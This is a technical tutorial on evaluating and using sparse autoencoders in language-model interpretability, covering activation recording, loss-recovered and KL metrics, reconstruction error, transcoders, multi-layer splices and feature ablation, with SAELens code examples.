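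When an edit starts halfway through a text, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay unchanged, so a baseline run should start with an empty key-value cache. Schmitt-Ulms notes in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that a token's vector is valid only for the exact text before it. The same is true of the token's features, so a record of them needs to include the preceding tokens and any edits made to those tokens.

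### When the same text gives different features

A TopK SAE treats each token separately, but BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features over a training batch, so a token's active features can depend on the other tokens in the batch. With k = 1, for example, a token with feature values 3 and 1 keeps the 3 when encoded alone. If the batch also contains a token with values 5 and 4, BatchTopK keeps those two values and the first token has no active features. SAELens avoids this at inference by saving BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs, whose thresholds do not depend on the batch. With other code, you can check for this problem by comparing a prompt's activations when it is encoded alone and in a larger batch.

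JumpReLU SAEs are sensitive to rounding. A feature with a threshold of 2 and an encoder output of 2.005 has an activation of 2.005. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for large models, the numbers between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart, so 2.005 rounds to 2. That is not above the threshold, so the activation becomes zero. The same rounding would change a ReLU feature's activation by only 0.005.

Running the SAE in 32-bit removes the SAE's share of the rounding error but not the model's. Small numerical differences between batch sizes or GPUs can still turn a feature on or off if it is close to its threshold. When two recordings differ, it helps to check the values in `hook_sae_acts_pre` to see whether the features that changed were close to their thresholds.

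### Fast inference servers

The libraries described so far run models fairly slowly. Companies serve models with faster engines such as vLLM and SGLang, and several recent tools read activations inside these engines. The tools below export activations, and the researcher applies the SAE to the exported activations.

*vLLM-Lens*, a plugin from the UK's AI Security Institute, returns the residual stream at chosen layers for both prompt and generated tokens. Its developers generated 1,000 completions with the 30-billion-parameter model OPT-30B and recorded one layer. The plugin was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers, 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, and about 20% slower than vLLM without recording. The developers say the results may be biased because they ran the comparison on the cluster for which they had tuned the plugin. In a provisional test on one GPU, a newer version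 of nnsight matched the plugin's speed.

vLLM has had an export function of its own since version 0.18.0. It saves only the prompt's activations, so generated text has to go through a second time as a prompt. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of Qwen3-8B take 268 MB for 8,000 tokens in 16-bit numbers, too much to return in an ordinary server response, so the function writes them to a file together with the token IDs. This suits SAEs on the residual stream. For SAEs at other sites, DMI's *Beyond Hidden States* presents a competing tool that exports more types of activation.

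The largest recording of this kind is probably the one in Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, modified SGLang to record one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, on 3 billion tokens. The compressed activations took up about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token, and the company trained an SAE on them. One machine with eight GPUs handled 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines needed about six hours.

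Much of the work in such a system is matching activations to tokens. The server joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, without a separate batch dimension, and splits long prompts over several forward passes. Goodfire's code splits this list and labels each piece with the text it came from and its position in that text. A mistake at this step would be hard to notice, because the SAE would still produce plausible features, but for the wrong words. An easy safeguard is to run a few prompts through Hugging Face Transformers as well and compare the features token by token. Small numerical differences between the two are normal.

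## Checking that the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour

Recorded features describe the SAE's reconstruction, which may differ from the activation the model used. If the SAE missed something the model relies on for a task, studying the features will not explain how the model does that task. So before any analysis, it is worth making a replacement splice, in which the later layers receive only x_hat, and comparing its outputs with the original model's on the same text.

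### Loss recovered

The most common score is based on the model's cross-entropy loss (CE). At each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and CE is the average over all tokens. Loss recovered combines three such averages:

```
loss recovered = 1 − (CE_splice − CE_original) / (CE_zero − CE_original)
```

CE_zero is the loss when a hook sets the activation to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zero scores 0%. In SAELens, with a residual-stream SAE for layer 12, the calculation looks like this:

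```python
name = "blocks.12.hook_resid_post"
sae.use_error_term = False
clean  = model(tokens)                            # no SAE attached
splice = model.run_with_saes(tokens, saes=[sae])
zero   = model.run_with_hooks(tokens,
             fwd_hooks=[(name, lambda x, hook: torch.zeros_like(x))])

def ce(logits):
    return torch.nn.functional.cross_entropy(
        logits[:, :-1].flatten(0, 1), tokens[:, 1:].flatten())

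recovered = 1 - (ce(splice) - ce(clean)) / (ce(zero) - ce(clean))

log_p, log_q = clean.log_softmax(-1), splice.log_softmax(-1)
kl = (log_p.exp() * (log_p - log_q)).sum(-1).mean()
```

The last two lines compute the KL divergence, explained below. The code assumes texts of equal length, because padding tokens would distort both averages.

Conmy and Nanda, in *Activation Steering with SAEs* (2024), give the figures for an SAE with 131,072 features on the residual stream of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The splice raises the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, and zeroing the activation raises it above 10. Taking 10 as the zero loss gives

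```
1 − (3.06 − 2.88) / (10 − 2.88)  =  1 − 0.18 / 7.12  =  97.5%
```

Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so it rises by about 20%, from 17.8 to 21.3, even though that result sounds nearly perfect. Conmy and Nanda did not consider this a particularly good SAE, partly because most of its features were dead (they never activated).

### Why the zero baseline flatters

A model that gave each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.8. Zeroing the residual stream leaves GPT-2 XL not much better than that, because the stream at that point holds everything the model has computed about the token, including which token it is. Almost any reconstruction is better than zeros, so even poor SAEs score above 90%.

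In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with the SAE spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. They consider this compute equivalent a more natural measure than loss recovered. Calculating it requires knowing how loss falls with compute for that model family, which few people outside the company that trained the models know. A rough substitute is to compare the spliced model with a smaller model of the same family on the same text, provided the two share a tokenizer.

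The baseline also makes scores from different sites incomparable. Zeroing the output of one attention layer removes only that layer's contribution, which may raise the loss very little. If zeroing raises the loss by 0.10 and the SAE's reconstruction raises it by 0.02, the SAE scores 80%. This is far below the 97.5% for GPT-2 XL, even though the reconstruction raises the loss by only a ninth as much.

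Other measures avoid the zero baseline. McDougall and colleagues report the plain increase in loss, CE_splice − CE_original, for Gemma Scope 2. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) divides this increase by the original loss, which gives 6.3% for the GPT-2 XL example. The plain increase is probably the better default because it converts directly into perplexity. An increase of 0.1 always means a perplexity about 10.5% higher, however hard the text is to predict.

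Reconstruction error alone does not show whether an SAE preserves the model's behaviour. The usual measure of this error is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error from always predicting the average activation. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with target L0 values of 80 and 160. The higher L0 barely changed the explained variance but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues found that, at the same reconstruction error, TopK SAEs increased the model's loss less than other types did.

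### KL divergence

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that came next. The model's other predictions can change a great deal without affecting it. The KL divergence compares the whole distribution, with P for the original model's probabilities and Q for the spliced model's:

```
KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · ln( P(v) / Q(v) )      summed over every token v
```

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the following made-up case with a vocabulary of three tokens, "Mary" is the right answer:

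| Next token | Original model | Spliced model |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| John | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| the | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The cross-entropy is the same with and without the splice, so loss recovered is 100%. The KL divergence is 0.4 ln 4 − 0.1 ln 4, or 0.42, because the splice has moved probability from one wrong answer to another. This also raises the logit difference between Mary and John from 0.22 to 1.61, which looks like an improvement on the IOI task even though the right answer is no more likely than before.

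KL also has an advantage when averaging over many tokens. A splice usually improves some predictions and worsens others, and these changes partly cancel in the average loss but not in the average KL, because KL is never negative.

Splicing in an SAE sometimes lowers the loss. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE with 64 active features whose splice lowers the loss by 0.20, so that more than 100% of the loss is "recovered". *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar effect in the shallow layers of LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. Someone who wants to explain the original model should treat a lower loss as a deviation like any other, because it means the spliced model is computing something different.

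A KL value has no obvious scale, so it helps to also compute the KL from ablating the same activation. A reconstruction KL of 0.05 is reassuring if ablation gives 2, but bad if ablation gives 0.06.

### Testing the task itself

An SAE that does well on average text can still lose the one piece of information a task needs. The attention SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small are an example. The group measured loss recovered on ordinary text for every layer. For their IOI work, they spliced in one SAE at a time and measured the average logit difference and the KL divergence.

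| Layer | Loss recovered on ordinary text | Logit difference on IOI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | clearly lower |
| 1 | 78% | about the same |
| 2 | 90% | about the same |
| 3 | 84% | about the same |
| 4 | 88% | about the same |
| 5 | 85% | about the same |
| 6 | 82% | about the same |
| 7 | 83% | clearly lower |
| 8 | 76% | clearly lower |
| 9 | 83% | higher |
| 10 | 85% | higher |
| 11 | 89% | higher |

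The two columns are barely related. Layer 0 has the best loss recovered on ordinary text, so anyone using that score to choose a layer for IOI would have started there, but it fails on IOI. Layer 1 has the second-worst score and passes.

The KL divergence was relatively high in layers 9 to 11, so the group concluded that these SAEs were probably breaking something, even though the increase there looks like a success. The three-token example above shows how this can happen. The group therefore treated only the early-middle layers as good enough for studying the task through features.

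They also replaced each layer's attention output with its average over similar prompts that contain three different names, so that no name is repeated. This indicates how much the task depends on that layer's attention output. If averaging the output hardly changes the logit difference, a good result for the SAE means little, because an SAE that lost everything specific to the prompt could also have passed.

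An average over prompts can still hide failures. For example, a splice could raise the logit difference on IOI prompts that name the indirect object first and lower it on the others. Computing the score separately for the two kinds of prompt, along with the share of prompts on which the model still gives the right name the higher logit, would catch this. For tasks with longer answers, one can instead generate text with the spliced model and score it the same way as the original model's text.

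### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors degraded the model's output much more than random errors of the same size. He used residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 Small with 24,576 features each, and about 2 million tokens of text in 128-token sequences. At each token he measured the distance between the activation and its reconstruction. He then ran the model once with the reconstruction and once with a random point at the same distance from the original activation, and compared the effects on the output.

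The reconstruction changed the output more than the random point did in every layer, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high and an increase in loss about 2 to 4 times as large. For SAEs on the attention output, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee found that the gap wasn't explained by reconstructions tending to be shorter than the originals. Errors building up across tokens didn't explain it either, since a gap of more than twofold remained in nearly every case when he replaced the activation of a single token. Results varied widely between tokens. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as a random error, and others did far more.

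A random direction is a weak comparison because an error along it usually has little effect on later layers. This weakens the finding's implication that SAEs systematically lose the information that matters most for the model's output, which had worried people. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, and they vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose that later layers respond mainly to 100 of these dimensions. On average, only 13% of a random error's squared length falls within them, and the rest has almost no effect. An SAE's error consists largely of parts of real activations, so much more of it falls in directions that affect later layers.

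Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, first confirmed Gurnee's result with fully random directions, then repeated the test with more realistic errors. One baseline was the difference between two real activations from other texts. The other was the difference between two random vectors drawn with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They scaled each difference to the length of the SAE's error and added it to the original activation. With either new baseline, the KL divergence was generally much closer to the SAE's, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same. The match was worse in some other layers, and they have no explanation for that.

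*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moves an activation gradually towards a target and records the step at which the model's output changes fastest. On average, this was step 41.1 when the target was another real activation, 41.5 when it was the SAE's reconstruction of one, and 52.5 when it was random. By this measure, GPT-2 responds to a reconstruction almost as it does to a real activation.

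So SAE errors are probably not unusually harmful for their size. They still do damage, as do other realistic errors of the same size. Adding random noise to an activation is therefore a poor way to estimate how much reconstruction error a model can tolerate. All of this evidence comes from GPT-2, so the comparison would be worth repeating on a current model. It needs only one extra run, in which a hook adds the difference between two stored activations, scaled to the length of the error term at each token.

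### Figures for current SAEs

The GPT-2 measurements are now mainly of historical interest, although the methods still apply. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports loss-recovered scores of 96.8% to 98.9% for a series of SAEs on Qwen3-8B with 64K features. The highest-scoring SAE had a data budget of 500 million and an L0 of 87. An SAE trained on a random 5 million scored 98.4% at almost the same L0. The lowest-scoring SAE had an L0 of only 63, so its greater sparsity may explain part of the gap.

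These scores also depend on the zero baseline. If zeroing the activation adds 9 to the loss, which is plausible for a residual stream, then a score of 98.9% means the loss rises by 0.10 and perplexity by about 10%, while 96.8% means the loss rises by 0.29 and perplexity by 33%. The 0.10 increase is in line with *ScopeSAE*, where splicing in either of two established SAE types with 64 active features raises the loss by 0.10 or 0.11. Current SAEs therefore still tend to make the model's predictions noticeably worse, though less so than in the GPT-2 XL example.

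SAE reconstruction is far from perfect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures 44 released SAEs on Wikipedia text. For layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, one 16k-feature SAE from the first Gemma Scope leaves 23% of the variance unexplained at an L0 of 38, and another leaves 19% at an L0 of 76. The release labels give L0 values of 36 and 70 for these SAEs, so a measured L0 within about 10% of the label is no cause for concern on a different kind of text.

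Layer depth seems to affect fidelity differently in different models. He and colleagues found that residual-stream and MLP SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B worked well in the first two layers, much worse in layers 2 to 4, and gradually better after that. In LLaDA, very sparse SAEs did more damage in the deeper layers. Results also conflict on which site is worst. McDougall and colleagues consistently measured a larger loss increase for residual-stream SAEs than for MLP or attention SAEs, whereas in Qwen3-1.7B the attention SAEs did worst. He and colleagues attached their attention SAEs after the output matrix W_O and McDougall and colleagues attached theirs before it, but nobody has shown that this explains the conflict.

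Many released SAEs come with published figures. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, for example, lists an L0 of 80 for an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and an average reconstruction length of 138 against 149 for the original activations. Such figures are best read as the favourable case, because McDougall et al. and He et al. both evaluated on the same kind of text as the training data, and an SAE may do worse on code, chat or another language.

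The hook should return the original activation at the first token and splice only the later ones. The training data for *Qwen-Scope* excluded activations of extreme length, which in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B mostly occur at the first token. The SAE therefore never learned to reconstruct them, and its output there may be very different from the original. Leaving the first token out of the average loss doesn't solve this, because every later token can attend to it. Running the check with and without splicing the first token shows how much of the damage comes from that token.

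### A checklist before the analysis

McDougall and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality, and none of these tests has an accepted pass mark. The limits below are therefore matters of judgement.

1. Test the splice code with an unedited error-preserving splice, as described earlier.
2. Run the replacement splice on ordinary text, at least some tens of thousands of tokens, and note the loss increase, the KL divergence and the L0. If the results are several times worse than the published ones, stop and look for a set-up mistake.
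3. Replace the activation with its average on the task prompts. If the task score hardly changes, choose another layer, because this one has too little to do with the task.
4. Run the replacement splice on the same prompts. If the score stays within a few per cent of the original and the KL is small compared with the KL from step 3, the features carry most of what the task needs, and an analysis based on features alone is reasonable.
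5. If the score falls, or if it holds or rises while the KL is high, try a neighbouring layer or an SAE with more active features. For Gemma Scope 2, Google recommends SAEs with a target L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks, but also offers some with 60 to 150.
6. If the research question requires this particular layer, keep the error term in every run, and claim only that the edited features have the measured effect, not that the features explain the whole behaviour.
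7. With the error term in place, set it to zero on the task prompts and compare the change with the effect of ablating the strongest features. If the error term matters more than any of them, stop using this SAE for the task.

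## What the reconstruction error contains and how to reduce it

Even a good SAE misses part of the activation, so anyone who splices one in has to decide what to do with the error term. An error-preserving splice keeps the model's original behavior, but part of the computation then runs through a vector that nobody has broken down into features. An analysis may then find that the error term at layer 15 matters, which explains very little about what the model is computing there.

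A replacement splice can show that the features alone are enough for a task, which an error-preserving splice cannot. But if the splice changes the model's behaviour, every later measurement describes the changed model. Ablating a feature may then do more harm than it would in the original model, if the discarded error term held a second copy of the same information. It may also do less harm, if the splice had already broken the step that used the feature.

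Keeping the error is therefore the safer default when measuring an edit's effect. How much this choice matters depends on what the error contains.

### How much of the error is predictable

If the error were pure noise, the activation would be no help in predicting it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted two linear predictions on 150,000 activations and scored them on another 97,000:

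```
squared length of the error:   ||error||² ≈ a · x + constant    R² mostly 70% to 95%
the error vector itself:       error ≈ B x + constant           R² 15% to 72%
```

A linear function of the activation x typically accounted for about half of the variance in the error vector (an R² of about 0.5), which suggests that the SAE mostly fails to learn whole groups of directions. Shrinkage alone does not explain this, although these Gemma reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the originals. If it did, the predicted error would point the same way as x, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the measured value was around 0.5.

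Wider SAEs remove some of this error, but not all of it. For SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 near 60, Engels and colleagues fitted this curve, where W is the number of features:

```
fraction of variance unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317)
```

The unexplained variance falls from 31% with 16,384 features to 22% with 1,048,576, so 64 times as many features remove less than a third of the error. The part that a linear map cannot predict stays at about 12% of the variance, so it grows from roughly two fifths of the error to more than half. If this trend continued, even an infinitely wide SAE would leave 18.6% of the variance unexplained. That figure is an extrapolation from one layer, though, and in some other layers the nonlinear part shrank a little with width. Wide SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as narrow ones.

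The linear part of the error probably contains more features that the SAE has not learned yet. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part, the SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part. Features from the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are small, so they are weak evidence that the two parts differ in kind. The model uses both parts, since adding either one back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

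A better encoder doesn't help much. Gradient pursuit, which searches for a good combination of decoder directions for each token instead of using the trained encoder, cut the total error by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

Percentages of unexplained variance are hard to compare across models. In some models, one direction accounts for nearly all the variance of the activations, and any SAE can reconstruct that direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Removing the largest principal component before computing the percentages makes them easier to compare. The term "dark matter" is also ambiguous. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), some papers use it for unexplained variance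 and others for the share of a circuit graph's paths that run through error terms, and the two measures aren't interchangeable.

A smaller error doesn't guarantee better features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses artificial data built from 3,200 known features. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but learned only 3 of those features closely, while a TopK SAE learned 99.9% of them. Error reduction alone is therefore not enough to judge the remedies below.

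### A task that depends on the error

A 2025 experiment on Gemma 2 2B tested how much subject-verb agreement depends on the error terms. For example, after "The girl that the assistants hate", the model has to choose a singular verb, such as "goes", although the nearest noun is plural. The score was the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, scaled so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with every feature and error term set to its average scores 0. The researchers kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the original logit difference exceeded 4, because the scaled score becomes erratic when that difference is small.

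They then set the residual-stream error terms at the last token to their averages in every layer except the last two. The score fell to 0.13, so the remaining features were far from sufficient for the task. Removing the errors from layers 11 to 18 alone lowered it to about 0.3. Removing them from shorter runs of layers lowered the score less, so testing one error term at a time would have underestimated their joint importance.

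The errors must contain some information about whether the subject is singular or plural, because copying in the error terms from a prompt with the opposite kind of subject pushed the model towards the other verb form. Later layers may also work badly on the unnatural activations that remain without the errors, but that alone can't explain this result.

The researchers also kept the errors ablated but restored the 25 most important features in each of layers 18 and 19 to their original values. This brought the score back to roughly 0.8. The errors in earlier layers may therefore contain intermediate results that the model uses to compute these later features. They suspected that the model builds such a feature over several layers, so an SAE trained on a single layer doesn't find it until it is complete. They tried to check this with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one set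 of features for several layers, but it trained poorly, and the question is still open.

### Training the SAE on the model's output

Because the usual training loss ignores the model's output, an SAE can spend features on directions that make no difference to it. In 2024 Braun, Taylor and colleagues, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the reconstruction part of the loss. They spliced the SAE into the frozen model during training and penalised the KL divergence from the original output:

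```
standard:            ||x − x_hat||²  +  λ · S(f)
end-to-end:          KL  +  λ · S(f)
end-to-end + later:  KL  +  λ · S(f)  +  β · (squared differences at later layers)
```

They tested all three on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small just before layer 6, and compared SAEs that raised the model's loss by similar amounts:

| Training | Active features per token (L0) | Features in use | Loss increase |
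|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end + later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At the same L0, splicing in either kind of end-to-end SAE raised the loss less than 45% as much as splicing in a standard SAE. The end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the standard SAE more features or more data did not close the gap in loss. The end-to-end SAEs scored no lower on automated measures of interpretability.

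With pure end-to-end training, the SAE can learn to produce the right output by a different route from the original model's. The activations in all later layers were much further from the originals than with a standard SAE, and two SAEs trained from different random starting points learned quite different features. Many sets of features can evidently give the same output, so finding one is weak evidence of which set the model uses. The third loss is meant to prevent this. With it, the later activations stayed about as close to the originals as with standard training, and the features were stable across starting points. This version is the better choice for studying how the model computes something.

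An error-preserving splice helps less with end-to-end SAEs. Their training doesn't require x_hat to be close to x at the hook point, so the error term can be large and may still contain a concept that the researcher ablates.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, reduced the compute needed by training the SAE in the standard way and adding the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, a few per cent of the usual training data. This closed 20% to 50% of the loss gap, the difference between the spliced and the original model's loss. On other tests of SAE quality, some scores rose and others fell, so the fine-tuned SAE preserves predictions better but its features are not reliably more useful.

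### Adapting the model to the SAE

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) leaves the SAE fixed and trains the language model to work with it. It uses LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and trains only those two. For a 2,304 by 2,304 weight matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 73,728 numbers instead of 5.3 million. The training brings the spliced model's output closer to the original model's.

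Adapting the model closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap for SAEs from the first Gemma Scope. If an SAE raises the loss by 0.10, the adapted model's loss would be 0.045 to 0.07 above the original's. Adaptation is a good option for someone who already has an SAE and wants a model that runs well on its features.

Adapting the model to the SAE produces a different model, which is a serious flaw for someone who wants to explain the original. If the SAE drops a concept that the model needs, a later layer can learn to infer that concept from other features that usually accompany it. The loss recovers, but ablating one of those features then has an effect that it didn't have in the original model. A result from an adapted model therefore needs to be confirmed in the original, for example by making the same edit there with an error-preserving splice.

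Fine-tuning the SAE avoids this problem and seems to work about as well, so there is little reason to change the model instead. Karvonen found that KL fine-tuning, LoRA and simple linear adapters gave similar improvements, and that combining them added little. They probably all correct the same easily fixed part of the error.

### Transcoders

An SAE on an MLP's output describes what the layer wrote to the residual stream, but not how the layer computed it from its input. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output through a sparse set of features, so it stands in for the layer's computation. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear shortcut and called the result a skip transcoder:

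```
T(x) = W_2 TopK(W_1 x + b_1) + W_skip x + b_2        trained to match MLP(x)
```

Here x is the input to the MLP. Each feature reads a direction in that input and writes a direction to the output, which makes it possible to follow a feature through the layer. Sparse features represent a linear map poorly, so the shortcut handles the linear part and the features handle the rest.

Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs and skip transcoders on the same MLP layers with 32 active features, then replaced the MLP's output with each one's prediction. The loss rose by these amounts:

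| Model | SAE | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The shortcut accounts for the lower loss. A transcoder without it raised the loss on Pythia-160M by 1.23%, more than the SAE did. The transcoders' features were also easier to explain. When another language model had to judge from a written explanation whether a feature was active in a text, it was right 79.6% of the time for Gemma's skip transcoder and 75.8% for the SAE.

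The shortcut term W_skip x passes from input to output without going through any feature, so ablating every feature would leave it in place. Like an error term, it may contain part of the concept under study, but it is a known linear map that a researcher can inspect. Even if the transcoder's output closely matches the MLP's, the transcoder may still compute that output in a different way. To keep the original behaviour during an edit, one can also run the real MLP and add back the difference MLP(x) − T(x), as with an SAE.

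A transcoder imitates a component, usually an MLP, so it can't replace an SAE that decomposes the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues note that adding the identity matrix to W_skip turns it into a "residual stream transcoder", but this version copies the whole incoming stream past the features, so the features only describe what the MLP adds. A skip transcoder is probably the better tool for studying what an MLP does, but studying everything the model represents at a given point still requires an SAE on the residual stream.

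### Several SAEs in one forward pass

Tracing a computation from start to finish requires features at several layers, and the errors of one SAE can affect the next. Without error terms, SAEs can be spliced in at several layers in two ways. In a sequential splice, each SAE encodes the activation from the current run, which the earlier SAEs have already changed. Alternatively, one can compute all the reconstructions from an ordinary run, store them, and patch them in, so that every SAE encodes the kind of activation it was trained on.

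Stored reconstructions can make residual-stream SAEs look far better than they are. Each one replaces the entire residual stream, so a stored reconstruction at layer 18 overwrites the effects of the splices at layers 0, 6 and 12. If the splice covers all tokens, the output depends only on the last SAE. When SAEs are spliced at the attention or MLP outputs instead, their stored errors add up in the stream. Ten unrelated errors of length 1 have a combined length of about 3.2, and ten that point the same way have a combined length of 10. Layers without an SAE then process the changed stream and can increase or reduce the error. Sequential splicing is the realistic test for a claim about several layers.

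The developers of HookedSAETransformer used it for their IOI work on GPT-2 Small. They spliced attention SAEs into groups of layers that contain heads with the same role:

| Layers | What the heads do | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3 | detect that a name occurs twice | damaged |
| 2, 4 | attend to the previous token | preserved |
| 5, 6 | find an earlier occurrence of the current token | preserved |
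| 7, 8 | steer later attention away from the repeated name | damaged |
| 9, 10, 11 | copy the name they attend to | damaged |

Layer 3 passed on its own, but the group that contains it fails, as does layer 0. Because the damaged groups include the start and end of the computation, the developers could not trace the whole task through features. They suggest that the middle layers use general features, such as "this token is a duplicate", while late layers need a separate feature for each name. Name-specific features are rare in the training data, so they are harder for an SAE to learn.

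Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, tackle a different cause of trouble, which is that neighbouring SAEs learn the same information again and again. Most of a residual stream is carried over from earlier layers. Their residualized SAEs first predict the later activation from the earlier one with a linear map, then learn features only for what the prediction misses. For layers 6 and 12:

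```
r_12     = x_12 − (A x_6 + c)
x_hat_12 = A x_hat_6 + c + SAE(r_12)
```

In a sequential splice, the hook computes the prediction from the previous SAE's reconstruction. If an error at layer 6 reaches layer 12 as the linear map predicts, subtracting that prediction removes the error from the second SAE's input.

Sequentially splicing four to seven SAEs into Gemma 2 9B, each with 65,536 features and 160 of them active, raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs and by 0.74 to 1.09 for residualized ones. The residualized SAEs did much better but still doubled or tripled perplexity, while the ordinary SAEs raised it five- to elevenfold. With stored activations, the residualized SAEs raised the loss by only 0.03 to 0.06, so that test can greatly understate the loss from sequential splicing. On Pythia-1.4B, residualized SAEs did better in the sequential test with 160 or 320 active features,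 but ordinary SAEs did better when the codes were very sparse.

Part of the advantage comes from the design. An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct the entire residual stream at its layer from its own active features. A residualized SAE adds its features to a vector built from those of all the earlier SAEs, so the last reconstruction in a chain of four can draw on four times as many. The drawback is that "the features at layer 18" become harder to interpret, since they no longer describe the whole activation there.

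Poduval and colleagues also measured whether the damage from several SAEs is the sum of the damage from each:

```
overinteraction = joint loss increase − sum of the single-SAE increases
```

If three SAEs each raise the loss by 0.3 when spliced in alone, and together they raise it by 0.5, the overinteraction is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs had large negative values, especially with few active features, so their errors overlapped. Residualized SAEs had values much closer to zero with 80 or more active features. This makes the effect of a joint splice easier to predict from single-layer tests, though not necessarily smaller. In one editing test, ablating features from residualized SAEs was less effective than ablating ordinary SAE features at removing an unwanted association from a classifier without harming its accuracy.

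None of the current methods makes a long chain of replacement splices safe, so most multi-layer experiments should keep the error terms. There is then one more choice to make. Suppose a researcher edits a feature at layer 12 and has a second SAE at layer 20. If the second error term comes from the edited run, as it does by default in SAELens, the full effect of the edit passes through. If the code instead uses the error stored from the unedited run, only the changes that the second SAE's features capture can pass:

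```python
early.use_error_term = late.use_error_term = True
_, clean = model.run_with_cache_with_saes(tokens, saes=[early, late])

feats = "blocks.12.hook_resid_post.hook_sae_acts_post"
error = "blocks.20.hook_resid_post.hook_sae_error"
logits = model.run_with_hooks_with_saes(tokens, saes=[early, late],
    fwd_hooks=[(feats, edit),                           # the edit at layer 12
               (error, lambda e, hook: clean[error])])  # the stored error
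```

Running the edit with and without the last line shows how much of the edit's effect depends on the second SAE's error term. If the effect nearly disappears with the stored error, the features at layer 20 do not explain how the edit reaches the output.

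## Editing features during a run

An edit changes a feature's activation between the encoder and the decoder. How to interpret the resulting change in the output depends on the kind of edit. Setting a feature to zero tests whether the output depends on that feature, while holding it at a high value tests how strong activation affects the output.

### Six kinds of edit

In the table, f_i is the activation of feature i at one token and d_i is its decoder direction. The third column assumes that the error term stays in place.

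| Edit | New value of feature i | Added to x | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −f_i d_i | Does the output depend on the feature being active here? |
| Mean ablation | m_i, its average | (m_i − f_i) d_i | Does the output depend on how the feature differs from its average? |
| Scaling | s f_i | (s − 1) f_i d_i | How does the output vary with the feature's strength where it is already active? |
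| Clamping | c | (c − f_i) d_i | What does the model do when the feature has this value at every edited token? |
| Adding | f_i + a | a d_i | What does extra activation do, whatever the feature's value was? |
| Patching | g_i, its value on another prompt | (g_i − f_i) d_i | Does the feature carry a difference between the two prompts that matters? |

Zero is a more natural reference value for SAE features than for neurons, because most features are inactive at most tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of SAEs trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, treats inactivity as a feature's default condition. If a feature is active on one token in a hundred, with a typical value of 20 when active, its average over ordinary text is 0.2, so mean ablation does almost the same as zero ablation.

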